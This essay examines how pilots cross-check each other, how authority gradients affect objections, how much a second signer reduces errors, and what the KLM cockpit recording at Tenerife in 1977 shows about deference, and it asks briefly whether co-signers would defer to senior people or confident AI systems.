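# Cross-checking between pilots, and whether human co-signers defer to senior people and AI systems

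## How two pilots check each other

An airliner flies with at least two pilots, a captain and a first officer. Large aircraft used to carry a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well, until automation and more reliable equipment made them unnecessary. European rules require two pilots on every turbojet and on any turboprop with more than nine passenger seats. One reason is that somebody has to land the aircraft if the captain falls ill. Another is that two pilots can catch each other's errors. Each has a duty to verify the other's actions, readings and decisions before their effects become irreversible, which pilots call a *cross-check*.

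### Rank and task

*Captain* and *first officer* are ranks. The captain is the legal commander and is responsible for the aircraft, its passengers and its crew, even when the first officer is flying. The first officer is second-in-command. *Pilot flying* and *pilot monitoring* are tasks, and either rank can do either one. *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives standard definitions. The pilot flying controls the path of the aircraft. The pilot monitoring watches the flight path and the systems, calls out any deviation, and intervenes if necessary. At all times, one pilot is flying and the other is monitoring. To swap tasks, one pilot assigns the controls aloud and the other accepts them aloud.

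Pilots commonly alternate who flies each leg, which is one flight from take-off to landing. This keeps both in practice, and the first officer, who will probably want a command one day, can often log the hours towards a full airline licence. It also changes who monitors whom. A captain usually finds it easy to correct a first officer, but when the captain is flying, the first officer has to object to someone more senior.

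Older documents call the monitoring pilot the "pilot not flying". The FAA wrote in *AC 120-71A* (2003), an earlier edition of the same guidance, that this name "misses the point", because studies of crews and accidents had shown how much depends on that pilot's monitoring. US Airways had already changed the name in its own manuals. Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002) describe the change and the practice behind it in *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety*. Airlines typically listed the radios, landing gear, flaps and flight log as the non-flying pilot's duties and left monitoring off the main list. The paper also describes how monitoring well can reflect badly on a pilot. A first officer watching the captain steer through a complicated taxi route may be late loading the take-off data into the flight computer, and the captain notices the delay rather than the monitoring.

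### The checks on one approach

Suppose the captain is flying and the aircraft is still in the cruise. The checking starts with a briefing, in which the crew talk through the coming approach, including the descent, the speeds and the plan for slowing down. The monitoring pilot can then compare the flying with the agreed plan. From audits of US Airways flights, Sumwalt and colleagues report that crews who briefed after starting down made 1.6 times more errors in the descent, approach and landing than crews who briefed before. Late briefings may not have caused the errors, since a crew that briefs late may already be behind for some other reason. Still, a briefing during the descent takes up the monitoring pilot's attention when the aircraft most needs watching.

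Crews work through checklists by challenge and response. One pilot reads out an item, the "challenge", and the other looks at the switch or lever and answers with its state. (Pilots also use "challenge" to mean a statement or action by which the checker tells a colleague that an error may be under way.) The FAA prefers answers that give the actual setting. A pilot who must answer "2" to "autobrake" has to look, whereas "set" or "checked" can be said out of habit. The FAA also warns that crews sometimes see what they expect to see, and it asks both pilots to confirm critical items such as landing gear and flaps.

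Each pilot has a separate set of main instruments, and *instrument comparison* means checking one set against the other. An altimeter works from air pressure, so it shows the wrong height if a pilot enters the wrong pressure for the airport. This is why the FAA wants both pilots to agree wherever two devices need the same setting. US Airways created a similar routine for flight computer entries. In the air, the pilot making an entry confirms it with the other pilot, activates it, monitors what the aircraft does, and intervenes if it doesn't respond as expected.

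At lower altitudes, the monitoring pilot makes *standard callouts*, which are set phrases for particular events. One comes 1,000 feet before the altitude at which the aircraft should level off, and Sumwalt and colleagues treat habitually missing it as a sign that the pilot has stopped monitoring properly. Other callouts report deviations. If the aircraft drifts above the glide path, the monitoring pilot says "one dot high" (a dot is a mark on the instrument's scale), and the captain should answer "correcting" and fix the deviation. The FAA also advises airlines to decide in advance when the monitoring pilot should take over. One trigger it suggests is two challenges with no response or correction. In its example, the monitoring pilot says "I have control, going around".

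To *go around* is to abandon the landing, climb away and, usually, try again. The Flight Safety Foundation's briefing note *Stabilized Approach* says an approach must be within set limits by 1,000 feet above the airport when the crew are flying on instruments, or by 500 feet in good visibility. The aircraft must be on the correct path and in its landing configuration, at a speed between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it, and sinking no faster than 1,000 feet a minute. The crew must also have finished every briefing and checklist. If the approach is outside these limits at that height or at any point below it, the crew must go around at once. Some operators add an earlier check, typically 500 feet higher, at which the crew must correct any problem but may continue. The reference article *Stabilised Approach* calls the higher check a "should" gate and the lower one a "must"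 gate.

Crews mostly ignore this rule, even though it should make objecting easy by letting the monitoring pilot point to a reading instead of judging the captain's skill. A foundation executive says in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) that about 96 percent of approaches are stable, and that only around 3 percent of the other 4 percent end in a go-around. So about 3.9 percent of all approaches, or one in 26, continue in breach of the policy.

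Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, drew on worldwide surveys of pilots and managers to explain this. Pilots did not find the criteria realistic, managers were largely disengaged, and cockpit communication did little to support the decision. The 3 percent figure therefore does not measure how often first officers defer to captains, because in many of those cockpits both pilots may have been content to land. It does show that putting a number in a manual is not enough to produce a second judgement.

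The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety Notice SN-2026/008* (2026) estimates from 2024–2025 data that an approach continued while unstable is 80 to 100 times more likely to lead to an adverse outcome. Many such approaches still end in an uneventful landing, which crews can wrongly take as proof that the margin was adequate.

Pilots can also keep making a callout after they have stopped doing the check behind it. Aviation Week's *Three Steps To Stabilized Approaches, Part 1* opens with a monitoring pilot who called "stable" at 500 feet while the aircraft was in a 30-degree bank. The pilot flying asked "Really?", got no answer, and landed without incident.

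### The authority gradient

Whether a monitoring pilot speaks up depends partly on who the other pilot is. The *authority gradient* is the difference in perceived authority, status and expertise between two people working together. Writers usually credit the idea to the British ergonomist Elwyn Edwards, who wrote about a "trans-cockpit authority gradient" in the 1970s, but the original text is hard to trace. AnttiK (2023), preparing academic work on the subject, asked for it on a pilots' forum after finding only citations, and was unsure whether it dated from 1975 or 1988. Because the gradient is a matter of perception, it depends on seniority, culture and reputation as well as rank, and a first officer is sometimes older and more experienced than the captain.

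The gradient is *steep* when the junior finds it hard to object. Writers commonly cite the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife as the worst case. James Albright, a retired pilot who writes about flight safety, gives a smaller example from Robert Gandt's book on Pan Am, *Skygods*. In 1971 a new first officer flew to Honolulu with a senior captain who had not wanted him there. The captain had still not called for the landing gear at 1,500 feet, and the first officer said nothing then or at 1,000 feet. At 600 feet he asked whether the captain wanted the gear down. The captain swore at him and, a couple of seconds later, ordered it down. Three days later the chief pilot told the first officer to keep his mouth shut if he wanted to keep his job. Later that year the same captain descended too early on an instrument approach and crashed a cargo aircraft, killing all four people aboard. The Honolulu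 story is second-hand and may be embellished, but the probable cause of the crash included "improper crew coordination".

In an *inverted* gradient, the junior pilot runs the flight. Albright's example is Northwest Airlines Flight 1482, at Detroit in 1990. The captain had returned from six years' leave to an airline that had been through a takeover, and he did not know the airport well. His first officer, still on probation, talked up his own record until the captain trusted him to navigate across the airport in poor weather. They strayed onto a runway, where another airliner hit their plane.

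A *flat* authority gradient leaves the two pilots on roughly equal terms, so either can object without much discomfort. Crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and challenge one another, aimed early on to flatten steep gradients. But a gradient can be too flat. The British regulator's human-factors handbook, as summarised in Psych Safety's *CAP 737*, cites Delta Flight 1141 at Dallas–Fort Worth in 1988, where a near laissez-faire climate allowed off-task conversation at critical times.

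Albright goes further and rejects a flat authority gradient as a goal. He cites a Gulfstream business jet that ran off a runway in 2014 at more than 150 knots. Its two pilots took turns as captain, flew as equals, and had both fallen into the habit of skipping checklists and flight-control checks. He thinks neither felt responsible for correcting this, so a captain should keep slightly more authority, listening to the crew when there is time and deciding when there is not. This is an experienced pilot's interpretation of a few accidents, and the pilots' shared bad habit may explain the Gulfstream accident better than their equal rank does. Either way, a flat gradient makes it easier to object but doesn't give either pilot a reason to look for problems.

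### The four steps of a second check

The landing-gear story contains four steps, and any second check depends on all of them. The checker must notice the error, trust their own doubt, and voice it, and the other person must then heed it.

Failures to notice a problem are harder to detect than other failures in cross-checking. After a corporate turboprop flew into the ground on approach, the surviving pilot, who had been monitoring, told Sumwalt or a colleague that he could have prevented the accident if he had been watching the instruments. He had no doubts to suppress because he had not seen what would have raised them. The FAA adds that pilots are often unaware that their monitoring has got worse.

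A monitoring pilot can notice a deviation and still explain it away. The Flight Safety Foundation's list of factors in unstable approaches includes the monitoring pilot's excessive confidence that the pilot flying will correct the problem in time. It also includes pilots relying too much on each other to make the call. Each pilot may then take the other's silence as evidence that all is well.

The authority gradient interferes most with voicing a concern. A pilot who replied to AnttiK on the forum wrote that he used to go along with a difficult captain unless the captain was about to kill them, at which point he shouted. This is one anonymous account, though many people with a hard boss would recognise the policy. A pilot who follows it speaks up only when little time remains to act on the warning.

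The captain may not listen to the monitoring pilot. In *go around nah it will be fine*, Albright collects accidents in which one pilot called for a go-around and the other continued the approach, including Alitalia Flight 404 at Zurich in 1990. He believes this happens more often than pilots admit, usually under a steep authority gradient, and that the captains usually avoid an accident. The takeover rule exists for this case. It lets the monitoring pilot act without the captain's agreement, but it also requires a junior pilot to take control from the aircraft's commander.

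Because each step depends on the one before, the chance that a check stops an error is a product:

P(stopped) = P(notice) × P(trust, having noticed) × P(voice, having trusted) × P(heeded, having voiced)

In a hypothetical case where each of the four steps succeeds nine times in ten, the whole check succeeds about 66 percent of the time. If the checker speaks up about only half of their doubts and the other three steps stay at nine in ten, the check succeeds about 36 percent of the time. Better instruments or closer attention could not raise that above 50 percent unless the checker also spoke up more often.

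### From the cockpit to the co-signature

A *co-signature* is a separate person's approval that a decision needs before it can take effect. The *first signer* is the person or system that proposes the decision, and the *co-signer* is the person who must approve it. The FAA recommends a closely related check for navigation settings made before departure, in which one crew member programs the computers and another independently confirms the work, if possible before the aircraft moves.

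Co-signing a decision resembles flying with two pilots in that two people answer for one act, even if one carries the final responsibility, and one usually has more standing than the other. Co-signing has the advantage that a decision stops without its second signature, whereas an approach continues if the first officer stays silent. But this protection depends on the co-signer's judgement, and a co-signer can sign without checking the decision, just as a pilot can call an approach "stable" during a steep turn.

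The danger in both settings is *deference*, which means substituting another's judgement for one's own. People defer because they believe the other judgement is better, or because objecting is difficult or risky. A co-signer can have both reasons to defer to a senior principal, meaning someone with authority over them. An AI system cannot sack anyone or hold a grudge, so much of the difficulty and risk may disappear. But the co-signer may believe more strongly that the system's judgement is better, particularly when it sounds confident and is usually right. Would people asked to co-sign for a senior principal, or for a confident AI system, behave as first officers have beside their captains?

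## How much safety a second judgement adds

A short formula shows how much a co-signature can achieve. The first signer gets a decision wrong with probability *e*. The co-signer notices the error in time with probability *d* and, having noticed, challenges it with probability *c*. The first signer heeds the challenge with probability *h*. (Here *c* combines two of the four steps, trusting one's own doubt and voicing it.) The error then survives with probability:

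e(1 − dch)

If the first signer errs once in a hundred decisions and *d*, *c* and *h* are all 0.9, 27 errors survive in 10,000 decisions, compared with 100 for one signer working alone. If the co-signer challenges only half of the errors they notice, 60 survive, more than twice as many, though both people are as skilled as before.

The formula can mislead when someone puts averages into it. An organisation might have a *d* of 0.9 for every pair of signers, but a *c* and *h* of 0.9 in half the pairs and 0.1 in the rest. The pairs with the higher values would leave 27 errors in 10,000 decisions, while the others would leave 99 because their checks do almost nothing. The overall figure of 63 describes neither group. A steep authority gradient could produce this pattern by lowering *c* and *h* together.

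The formula also leaves out the harm a co-signer can do by talking the first signer out of a correct decision. With all three factors at 0.9, the check corrects about 73 of the 100 errors in 10,000 decisions. A co-signer who wrongly reversed 73 of the 9,900 correct decisions would cancel that gain, if the new errors were as bad as the old ones. A co-signer who can only withhold approval usually does less damage, because a needless refusal often causes only a delay.

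### When both people make the same mistake

A co-signer who misses one error in ten when working alone may miss far more of the first signer's errors, because the two often share training, information and expectations. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), the standard method in nuclear engineering, allows for this in estimates of how often plant operators and their checkers will fail together. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) defines five levels of *dependence*, meaning how far one failure makes the next more likely. In the table, N is the probability that the checker would fail if the first person's failure had no influence.

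| Dependence | Chance that the checker fails after the first person has failed | If N = 0.1 | If N = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 0.060 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | 0.151 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.550 | 0.505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three middle formulas raise the checker's chance of failure from N toward 1, by a twentieth, a seventh or half of the gap. Under high dependence, even a checker who never erred alone would therefore miss half of the first person's errors. Reducing the checker's own error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent cuts the misses tenfold if the two people are independent, but only from 55 percent to 50.5 percent if dependence is high.

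In the survival formula, high dependence lowers *d* from 0.9 to 0.45. With *c* and *h* still at 0.9, about 64 errors survive per 10,000 decisions, slightly more than with an independent co-signer who keeps quiet about half of what they notice.

Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with a man checking his own tax return. If he immediately re-adds a column from the top, dependence is high. If he adds from the bottom, it is low, though he may still misread a badly written 3 as an 8 both times. If he waits a day and repeats the sums without looking at the old ones, the second calculation is essentially independent of the first. But he will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way on both days. A firm that prepares the return from his records depends on them completely and cannot catch a false but believable expense. A co-signer who sees only the first signer's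 summary of the facts has the same problem.

The handbook also advises that dependence grows as people become more alike in status, training and responsibility. This further complicates the case for a flat authority gradient, because two equals may be more likely to make the same mistake.

Swain and Guttmann estimate that a checker misses 10 percent of errors in a routine check with a checklist or written procedure. They raise this to 20 percent without written materials and lower it to 5 percent for an unusual, one-off check, because the checker will be more alert. They assume 50 percent when the checker also reads out the steps to the colleague performing them, which is much like a cockpit checklist.

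Much of this happens because checkers who believe a colleague is reliable tend to miss the colleague's errors, even those in plain view. In the handbook's most extreme case, a supervisor tells an operator to restore a valve. Operators forget a single instruction like this only about once in a thousand times, so supervisors seldom check. If the operator does forget, there is a 90 percent chance, according to the handbook, that the supervisor will wrongly believe the job is done. The supervisor therefore reduces the error rate only from 0.001 to 0.0009.

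Adding more checkers soon stops helping. Swain and Guttmann cite an experiment by Harris and Chaney with electronics inspectors. The first inspection found 45 percent of the defects and the next two found about 15 percent more each, but inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing. Swain and Guttmann thought even this too optimistic for a power plant, since the inspectors knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge. For routine work, they count no added benefit from any checker after the second.

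These numbers come mostly from judgement. Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from factory inspection and their own experience of weapons production. They chose the middle levels of dependence partly because the alternatives gave implausible totals, and they called the values interim. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that analysts have used the equations unchanged for more than four decades.

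Yang and Park tried to measure dependence, meaning how far one failure raises the chance of a second toward certainty, from the errors of student operators on a nuclear simulator. Their estimates ran from about 20 to 100 percent of the way, whereas THERP's middle levels are 5, 14 and 50 percent. But these estimates are weak evidence about one person checking another, because each rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and the actions were successive steps by the same person.

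THERP also leaves out cases in which one error makes the next less likely, as may happen when a checker takes extra care with a novice. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) includes this possibility in its comparison with probability theory. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since developed a model, published in 2021, for examining how the first failure changes the situation in which people take later actions. The THERP formulas are useful for showing how shared errors limit a check, but they are a poor guide to how often a particular co-signer will fail.

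### When deferring is reasonable

Co-signers make mistakes too. If the first signer is much more accurate, a co-signer who disagrees is usually the one who is wrong.

Suppose a first signer and a co-signer each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a large payment is legitimate. The first signer is wrong 1 percent of the time, the co-signer is wrong 5 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. In 10,000 decisions, the first signer makes 100 errors, and the co-signer disagrees with 95 of them. The co-signer also disagrees with 495 of the first signer's 9,900 correct answers. The first signer is therefore wrong in only 95 of the 590 disagreements, or 16 percent.

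For any error rate *e*, the probability that the first signer is wrong, given a disagreement, is:

P = 0.95e / (0.95e + 0.05(1 − e))

P is the probability that the co-signer is right when the two signers disagree. If the co-signer errs 5 percent of the time and the first signer errs 10 percent of the time, P is 0.68, so the co-signer should believe their own answer. P falls to 0.5 if the first signer also errs 5 percent of the time, to 0.16 at 1 percent, and to 0.019 at 0.1 percent, which a very accurate AI system might reach on a narrow task. A junior who thinks "the captain is probably right" may therefore be reasoning well and not merely being timid.

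The calculation assumes that the two signers' errors are independent. Shared errors make the co-signer's objections rarer and less credible. If the co-signer also makes half of the first signer's errors in the 1 percent case, those errors never produce a disagreement, and the first signer is wrong in only 10 percent of the remaining disagreements.

It also uses one accuracy figure for every question, although people are far more reliable about some things than others. A first officer may be worse than the captain at judging weather but just as good at seeing whether the landing gear is down. If both signers err 0.1 percent of the time about a simple fact, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. A co-signer should therefore consider how reliable each person is on the point in dispute, since the first signer's general reputation may be a poor guide to that.

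The co-signer also has to know the first signer's error rate, but usually has only an impression of it, which status can distort. If a senior principal errs 1 percent of the time but seems to err only 0.1 percent of the time, the co-signer will put the chance that the principal is wrong at about 2 percent instead of 16 percent.

### Stopping a decision that is probably right

It can be right to believe the first signer and still refuse to sign. Let L be the loss avoided by stopping a wrong decision, after subtracting the cost of the stop, and let C be the cost of stopping a correct one. Stopping pays on average when P × L is greater than (1 − P) × C, which means:

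L/C > (1 − P)/P

When the first signer errs 1 percent of the time, the threshold is about 5 to 1, so if needlessly delaying a payment costs $1,000, the co-signer should stop the payment whenever a mistake would cost more than about $5,200, even though there is an 84 percent chance that the payment is fine. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the threshold rises to about 53 to 1.

Many decisions meet even the higher threshold. A go-around usually uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, while a crash can kill everyone aboard. Go-arounds carry their own risks, which narrows the gap, but a first officer doesn't need to think the captain is probably wrong before calling for one. A stop can also be as small as asking the first signer to look again, which may take only a few seconds, so quite a slight doubt justifies it.

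A co-signer who always defers adds no safety. In the 1 percent case, all 100 errors in 10,000 decisions still go through. If every disagreement stops the decision, only the five errors that both people make get through, but 495 decisions are stopped needlessly. That many needless stops would be acceptable for missile launches but not for stationery orders.

The threshold applies only if a stop prevents the loss, the loss and the cost can be measured on one scale, and the co-signer weighs them as the organisation would. But a co-signer may suffer personally for objecting, while other people bear most of the loss from a bad decision. The first officer on the Honolulu flight risked his job by asking about the landing gear. He would also have been in the crash, so he had a stronger reason to speak than most office co-signers have.

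Frequent false alarms can weaken the check as well. When the first signer errs 0.1 percent of the time, the co-signer will raise about 53 mistaken objections for every correct one. The first signer may stop taking objections seriously, which lowers *h*, and the co-signer may tire of being wrong, which lowers *c*. The simple threshold leaves out these effects because it treats each decision separately. One remedy is for the co-signer to give the reading or fact behind each objection, so that the first signer can quickly tell good objections from bad ones.

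### Can a second person make things worse?

The survival formula treats *e* as fixed, but the first signer may become less careful when someone else is checking. The political scientist Scott Sagan raised a similar worry about nuclear security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Experts had urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Sagan gave three reasons why more guards might produce less security.

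Adding safeguards can create three problems. One is *common-mode error*, a failure that defeats several safeguards at once. An extra guard could cause one by secretly helping the attackers. Another is *social shirking*, in which each guard does less because others are on duty. The third is *overcompensation*, in which people take more risks because the extra protection makes them feel safer.

In 1994, two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq shot down two US Army helicopters, killing 26 people. The second pilot was supposed to confirm the identification independently, but he could not get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. According to Carroll's reply, *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (2004), each pilot assumed that the other had identified the helicopters correctly. The procedure called for two identifications, but each pilot could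 treat the other's words as the confirmation he needed.

Other replies accepted less of the argument. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, said that redundancy as Sagan discussed it had little relevance to nuclear security and recommended an approach based on assessing the risks. That objection applies less to a co-signature, because the second person is there to repeat a judgement.

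Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* added that new security measures could weaken guards' belief that they are valued members of a team, and cited some evidence of this at American plants. But Bunn noted, as Sagan had acknowledged, that these arguments only show the need to think carefully about the number of guards, and do not rule out a substantial benefit from adding more.

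In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Common-mode error made the system backfire, while social shirking made it inefficient and worsened the effect of common-mode error. Overcompensation did not make it backfire. Because the simulation was built on Sagan's hypotheses, it can show what would follow from them, but not how often real guards behave that way.

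By the survival formula, carelessness by the first signer would outweigh the benefit of a co-signature only if it raised their error rate by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *dch*). That factor is 3.7 when *d*, *c* and *h* are all 0.9, and 1.7 when *c* falls to 0.5 and the other two stay at 0.9.

Swain and Guttmann considered this possibility for nuclear plants and called it a misconception that removing the checker might improve reliability. They knew of no case there where the operator's extra errors outweighed those the checker caught. Their argument is persuasive for a checker who catches 90 percent of errors, since the operator would have to make ten times as many errors to cancel the benefit. It is much less persuasive for their supervisor who misses 90 percent, because an 11 percent rise would be enough.

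The danger is greatest when both people relax at once. Suppose the first signer's error rate doubles from 1 percent to 2 percent because someone else will check the work. The co-signer, trusting the first signer, notices only 45 percent of the errors and challenges half of those. The first signer still heeds nine challenges in ten. About 160 errors in 10,000 decisions then go uncorrected, compared with 100 for one careful person working alone.

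## Tenerife, 1977: two doubts raised in the last minute

On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off from Los Rodeos airport, on the Spanish island of Tenerife, while a Pan Am 747 was still taxiing along the same runway. The collision killed 583 people, including everyone aboard the KLM aircraft, and remains the deadliest accident in aviation history. Instructors often use it to teach that a crew must be willing to stop a senior captain. The cockpit recording supports that lesson only in part, because two members of the KLM crew did raise doubts in the last 66 seconds. The captain acted on the first and dismissed the second.

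### How two aircraft came to share a runway

Both flights were on their way to Las Palmas, on Gran Canaria, when a bomb exploded in the terminal there and the threat of another closed the airport. Many aircraft diverted to Los Rodeos, where they filled the parking area and blocked the taxiway beside the runway. When Las Palmas reopened, departing crews had to taxi along the runway. The tower told the KLM crew to go to the far end and turn around for take-off, and the Pan Am crew to follow and leave the runway by the third exit.

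By then, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, low cloud had hidden both aircraft from the tower. The controllers and the two crews knew each other's positions only from the radio. Pan Am's crew then missed their exit. NOVA's *The Final Eight Minutes*, an annotated version of the official transcript, suggests this was because the third exit needed a turn of roughly 135 degrees and the fourth was much easier. The Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway, short of the fourth exit, when the KLM aircraft started to move.

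### The last two minutes

The three crew members in the KLM cockpit were Captain Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, who was flying; First Officer Klaas Meurs, who was handling the radio; and Flight Engineer Willem Schreuder. They spoke Dutch to one another, so the English versions of their conversation are translations.

At 17:04:58, the tower told both crews that the runway's centreline lights were out of service, and the KLM crew acknowledged this at 17:05:05. At 17:05:41, with the aircraft at the end of the runway, Meurs said, "Wait a minute, we don't have an ATC clearance." The captain replied that he knew, and told him to ask for it. Three seconds later, Meurs radioed that KLM was ready for take-off and waiting for its ATC clearance.

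A crew needs both an *ATC clearance*, or route clearance, in which air traffic control gives the path to fly once airborne, and a *take-off clearance*, which is permission to start the take-off. Meurs had mentioned take-off and the route in one call. At 17:05:53 the controller answered with the route alone, giving a beacon, an altitude and a heading. But his message included "you are cleared" and "right turn after takeoff", and a crew impatient to leave could mistake it for permission to take off.

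At 17:06:09, Meurs began reading the route back so that the controller could check it. The captain released the brakes at 17:06:11, before Meurs had finished, and said "Let's go" a second later. Meurs ended his read-back with a phrase that the transcribers heard as "we're now at takeoff". The controller thought this meant that the aircraft was in position and waiting. His mistake is understandable, since the FAA reports that hardly anyone on the Spanish, American and Dutch investigating teams understood the phrase when they first heard the tape.

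The controller said "Okay" at 17:06:18. After a pause of almost two seconds, he told KLM to stand by for take-off and wait for his call. At the same moment, Pan Am's crew radioed that they were still taxiing down the runway. Either message might have stopped the take-off, but they overlapped on one frequency and produced a whistle in the KLM cockpit that lasted three or four seconds.

The next messages came through clearly. At 17:06:25, the controller asked Pan Am to report when the runway was clear, and Pan Am's crew said they would. At 17:06:32, 21 seconds after the captain had released the brakes, Schreuder asked, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain asked what he had said. At 17:06:34, Schreuder asked again, "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" A second later, the captain answered emphatically, "Oh, yes."

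Nobody objected again. NOVA and the FAA put the collision at 17:06:47, about 13 seconds after the repeated question. The Spanish report, however, puts the captain's exclamation at that time and the impact shortly afterwards.

### Why the captain accepted only one of them

Fifty-one seconds separate the two interventions. The captain, the crew and the difference in rank were the same, but much else had changed.

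| | First officer, 17:05:41 | Flight engineer, 17:06:32 and 17:06:34 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the flight | Before take-off | 21 seconds into the take-off |
| Wording | A statement that something was missing | A question about another aircraft |
| Captain's belief | He agreed | He disagreed |
| What accepting it required | Waiting for a radio reply | Abandoning the take-off |
| Result | The crew asked for the route clearance | The take-off continued |

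The first officer's doubt was easy for van Zanten to accept. He said he already knew the clearance was missing, so he did not have to admit a mistake, and he lost only a few seconds. Schreuder, however, was asking him to reconsider something he was already doing, when he had little attention to spare.

But Meurs's objection mentioned only the ATC clearance, which they had once the controller read out the route. The captain could then believe that he had fully dealt with the objection, even though they still had no permission to take off. On the recording, Meurs never told him that this second clearance was missing.

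Schreuder's question shows more doubt than knowledge. McCreary, Pollard and colleagues (1998), in *Human Factors*, print the exchange in Dutch, where the question also ends with "then" (*dan*). He seems to have assumed that Pan Am had left the runway, and to have doubted it only when he heard its crew promise to report leaving it. The captain's answer, *jawel*, is the Dutch word for contradicting a negative, so it could only mean that Pan Am was clear. An English "yes" might have been misunderstood.

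### The captain's standing

The authority gradient in this cockpit was steep. Van Zanten was KLM's chief instructor on the 747. Meurs had flown more than 9,000 hours, but only about 95 on that aircraft. McCreary and colleagues report that van Zanten had recently given him a check ride, a flight on which an examiner judges whether a pilot is competent, and might do so again. Meurs therefore had reason to trust the captain's knowledge of the 747 and to care about the captain's opinion of him.

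The captain's reputation was a poor guide to whether the runway was clear. He had spent more than ten years as an instructor and had only recently returned to regular routes. More importantly, his skill at flying a 747 could not help him know where the Pan Am aircraft was, and he could not see it. Schreuder, the flight engineer, was better informed because he had just heard a message that the captain seems not to have taken in.

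Schreuder may not have known that. An emphatic answer from an experienced captain suggests he has a reason for it, perhaps a radio call the others missed, so Schreuder could have believed him without being afraid of him.

### What the investigators concluded

Spain's *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) named the captain's conduct as the fundamental cause. He took off without clearance, did not obey the instruction to stand by, did not stop when Pan Am reported that it was still on the runway, and told the flight engineer emphatically that Pan Am had left it. The investigators listed factors that might explain how such an experienced pilot could do this, including his growing tension, the weather, the two simultaneous radio calls and the unclear language.

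The investigators raised the captain's prestige outside that list, in a discussion of human factors. They wrote that the first officer and the flight engineer made no further objections, "perhaps influenced by his great prestige", which made it hard to imagine such an expert making so large an error. This describes deference out of trust and doesn't mention fear of the captain.

The investigators were just as careful about the first officer. In a passage of the official report quoted in a Vietnamese reference article, *Thảm họa sân bay Tenerife*, they wrote that the circumstances "could have induced the co-pilot not to ask any questions", on the assumption that his captain was always right.

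The Spanish investigators seem to have given this idea little weight, since none of their three recommendations concerns how a junior crew member should challenge a captain. They asked for exact compliance with clearances, for standard language, and for controllers to avoid the word "take-off" in route clearances and leave enough time between the route clearance and the take-off clearance.

Later writers have often left out the investigators' "perhaps". In its list of lessons, the FAA says investigators believed the other crew members stopped questioning the captain because of his seniority. It also says the take-off went ahead because the flight engineer did not insist. That is too strong, since the aircraft had already been moving for about 20 seconds when he first spoke.

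The Dutch authorities read the accident differently. Their comments on the Spanish report stressed a mutual misunderstanding, in which the KLM crew believed they had permission to take off and the controller believed the plane was waiting. The Dutch director general of civil aviation told his country's board of inquiry that radio communication was the weakest link in the system and that the KLM crew had missed both vital messages because of the squeal. Extracts from his conclusions appear in *Tenerife crash*, a pilots' forum thread that 261A began in 2005.

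The Spanish investigators accepted that the noise had made the instruction to stand by less clear, but not that it was unintelligible. If they were right, the KLM crew had a fair chance to notice the warning, but if the Dutch were right, the crew heard "Okay" and then noise, which would have strengthened their belief that they could take off. The Dutch had an interest in an explanation that spread the blame beyond KLM, but part of it has independent support. Pan Am's captain said that when he heard the route clearance, he feared KLM might take it as permission to take off. That was why his crew hurried to report that they were still on the runway.

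The US Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) wrote a separate report. According to The Airline Pilots Forum and Resource's *KLM Pan Am Disaster*, the US National Transportation Safety Board could not issue one because the accident was in Spanish jurisdiction, so ALPA worked with human-factors specialists to produce an American-style investigation. A library catalogue dates the resulting *Aircraft Accident Report* to 1977, but that must be wrong, since the report comments on the Spanish findings of October 1978.

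ALPA's study group thought that Schreuder, the flight engineer, sounded unsure when he asked about Pan Am. It also wrote that both pilots answered him, but the published transcript contains an answer only from the captain. The difference matters to any argument about deference. If Meurs also said yes, he either shared the captain's belief or chose to support him, and Schreuder had two colleagues telling him he was wrong. If Meurs said nothing, he may have agreed, been reluctant to speak or been busy.

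### Other explanations

Several pressures help explain why the captain hurried. In December 1976, the Dutch government had introduced strict limits on how long a crew could work. Captains could no longer extend the working day at their discretion, and the FAA says that breaking the limit could bring a fine, imprisonment or the loss of a licence. The limit was so complicated to calculate that a crew could not do it in the cockpit. Van Zanten called KLM's operations office in Amsterdam from Tenerife, and the office told him that he would probably have no difficulty if he left before a certain time.

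The weather added to the pressure. Visibility on the runway was two to three kilometres 17 minutes before the accident, but only 300 metres five minutes before it. If it stayed low, the crew could not legally take off, and waiting might take them past their working limit. The Spanish investigators noted that the captain seemed "a little absent" from what the others were saying as take-off approached. He had asked more than once where he should leave the runway, although the tower had told him to continue to the end.

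These pressures explain the captain's mistake better than they explain why the others failed to stop it. The limit applied to the whole crew, so Meurs and Schreuder also had a reason to want to leave. But tiredness or impatience doesn't show that either of them knew the take-off was wrong and kept quiet.

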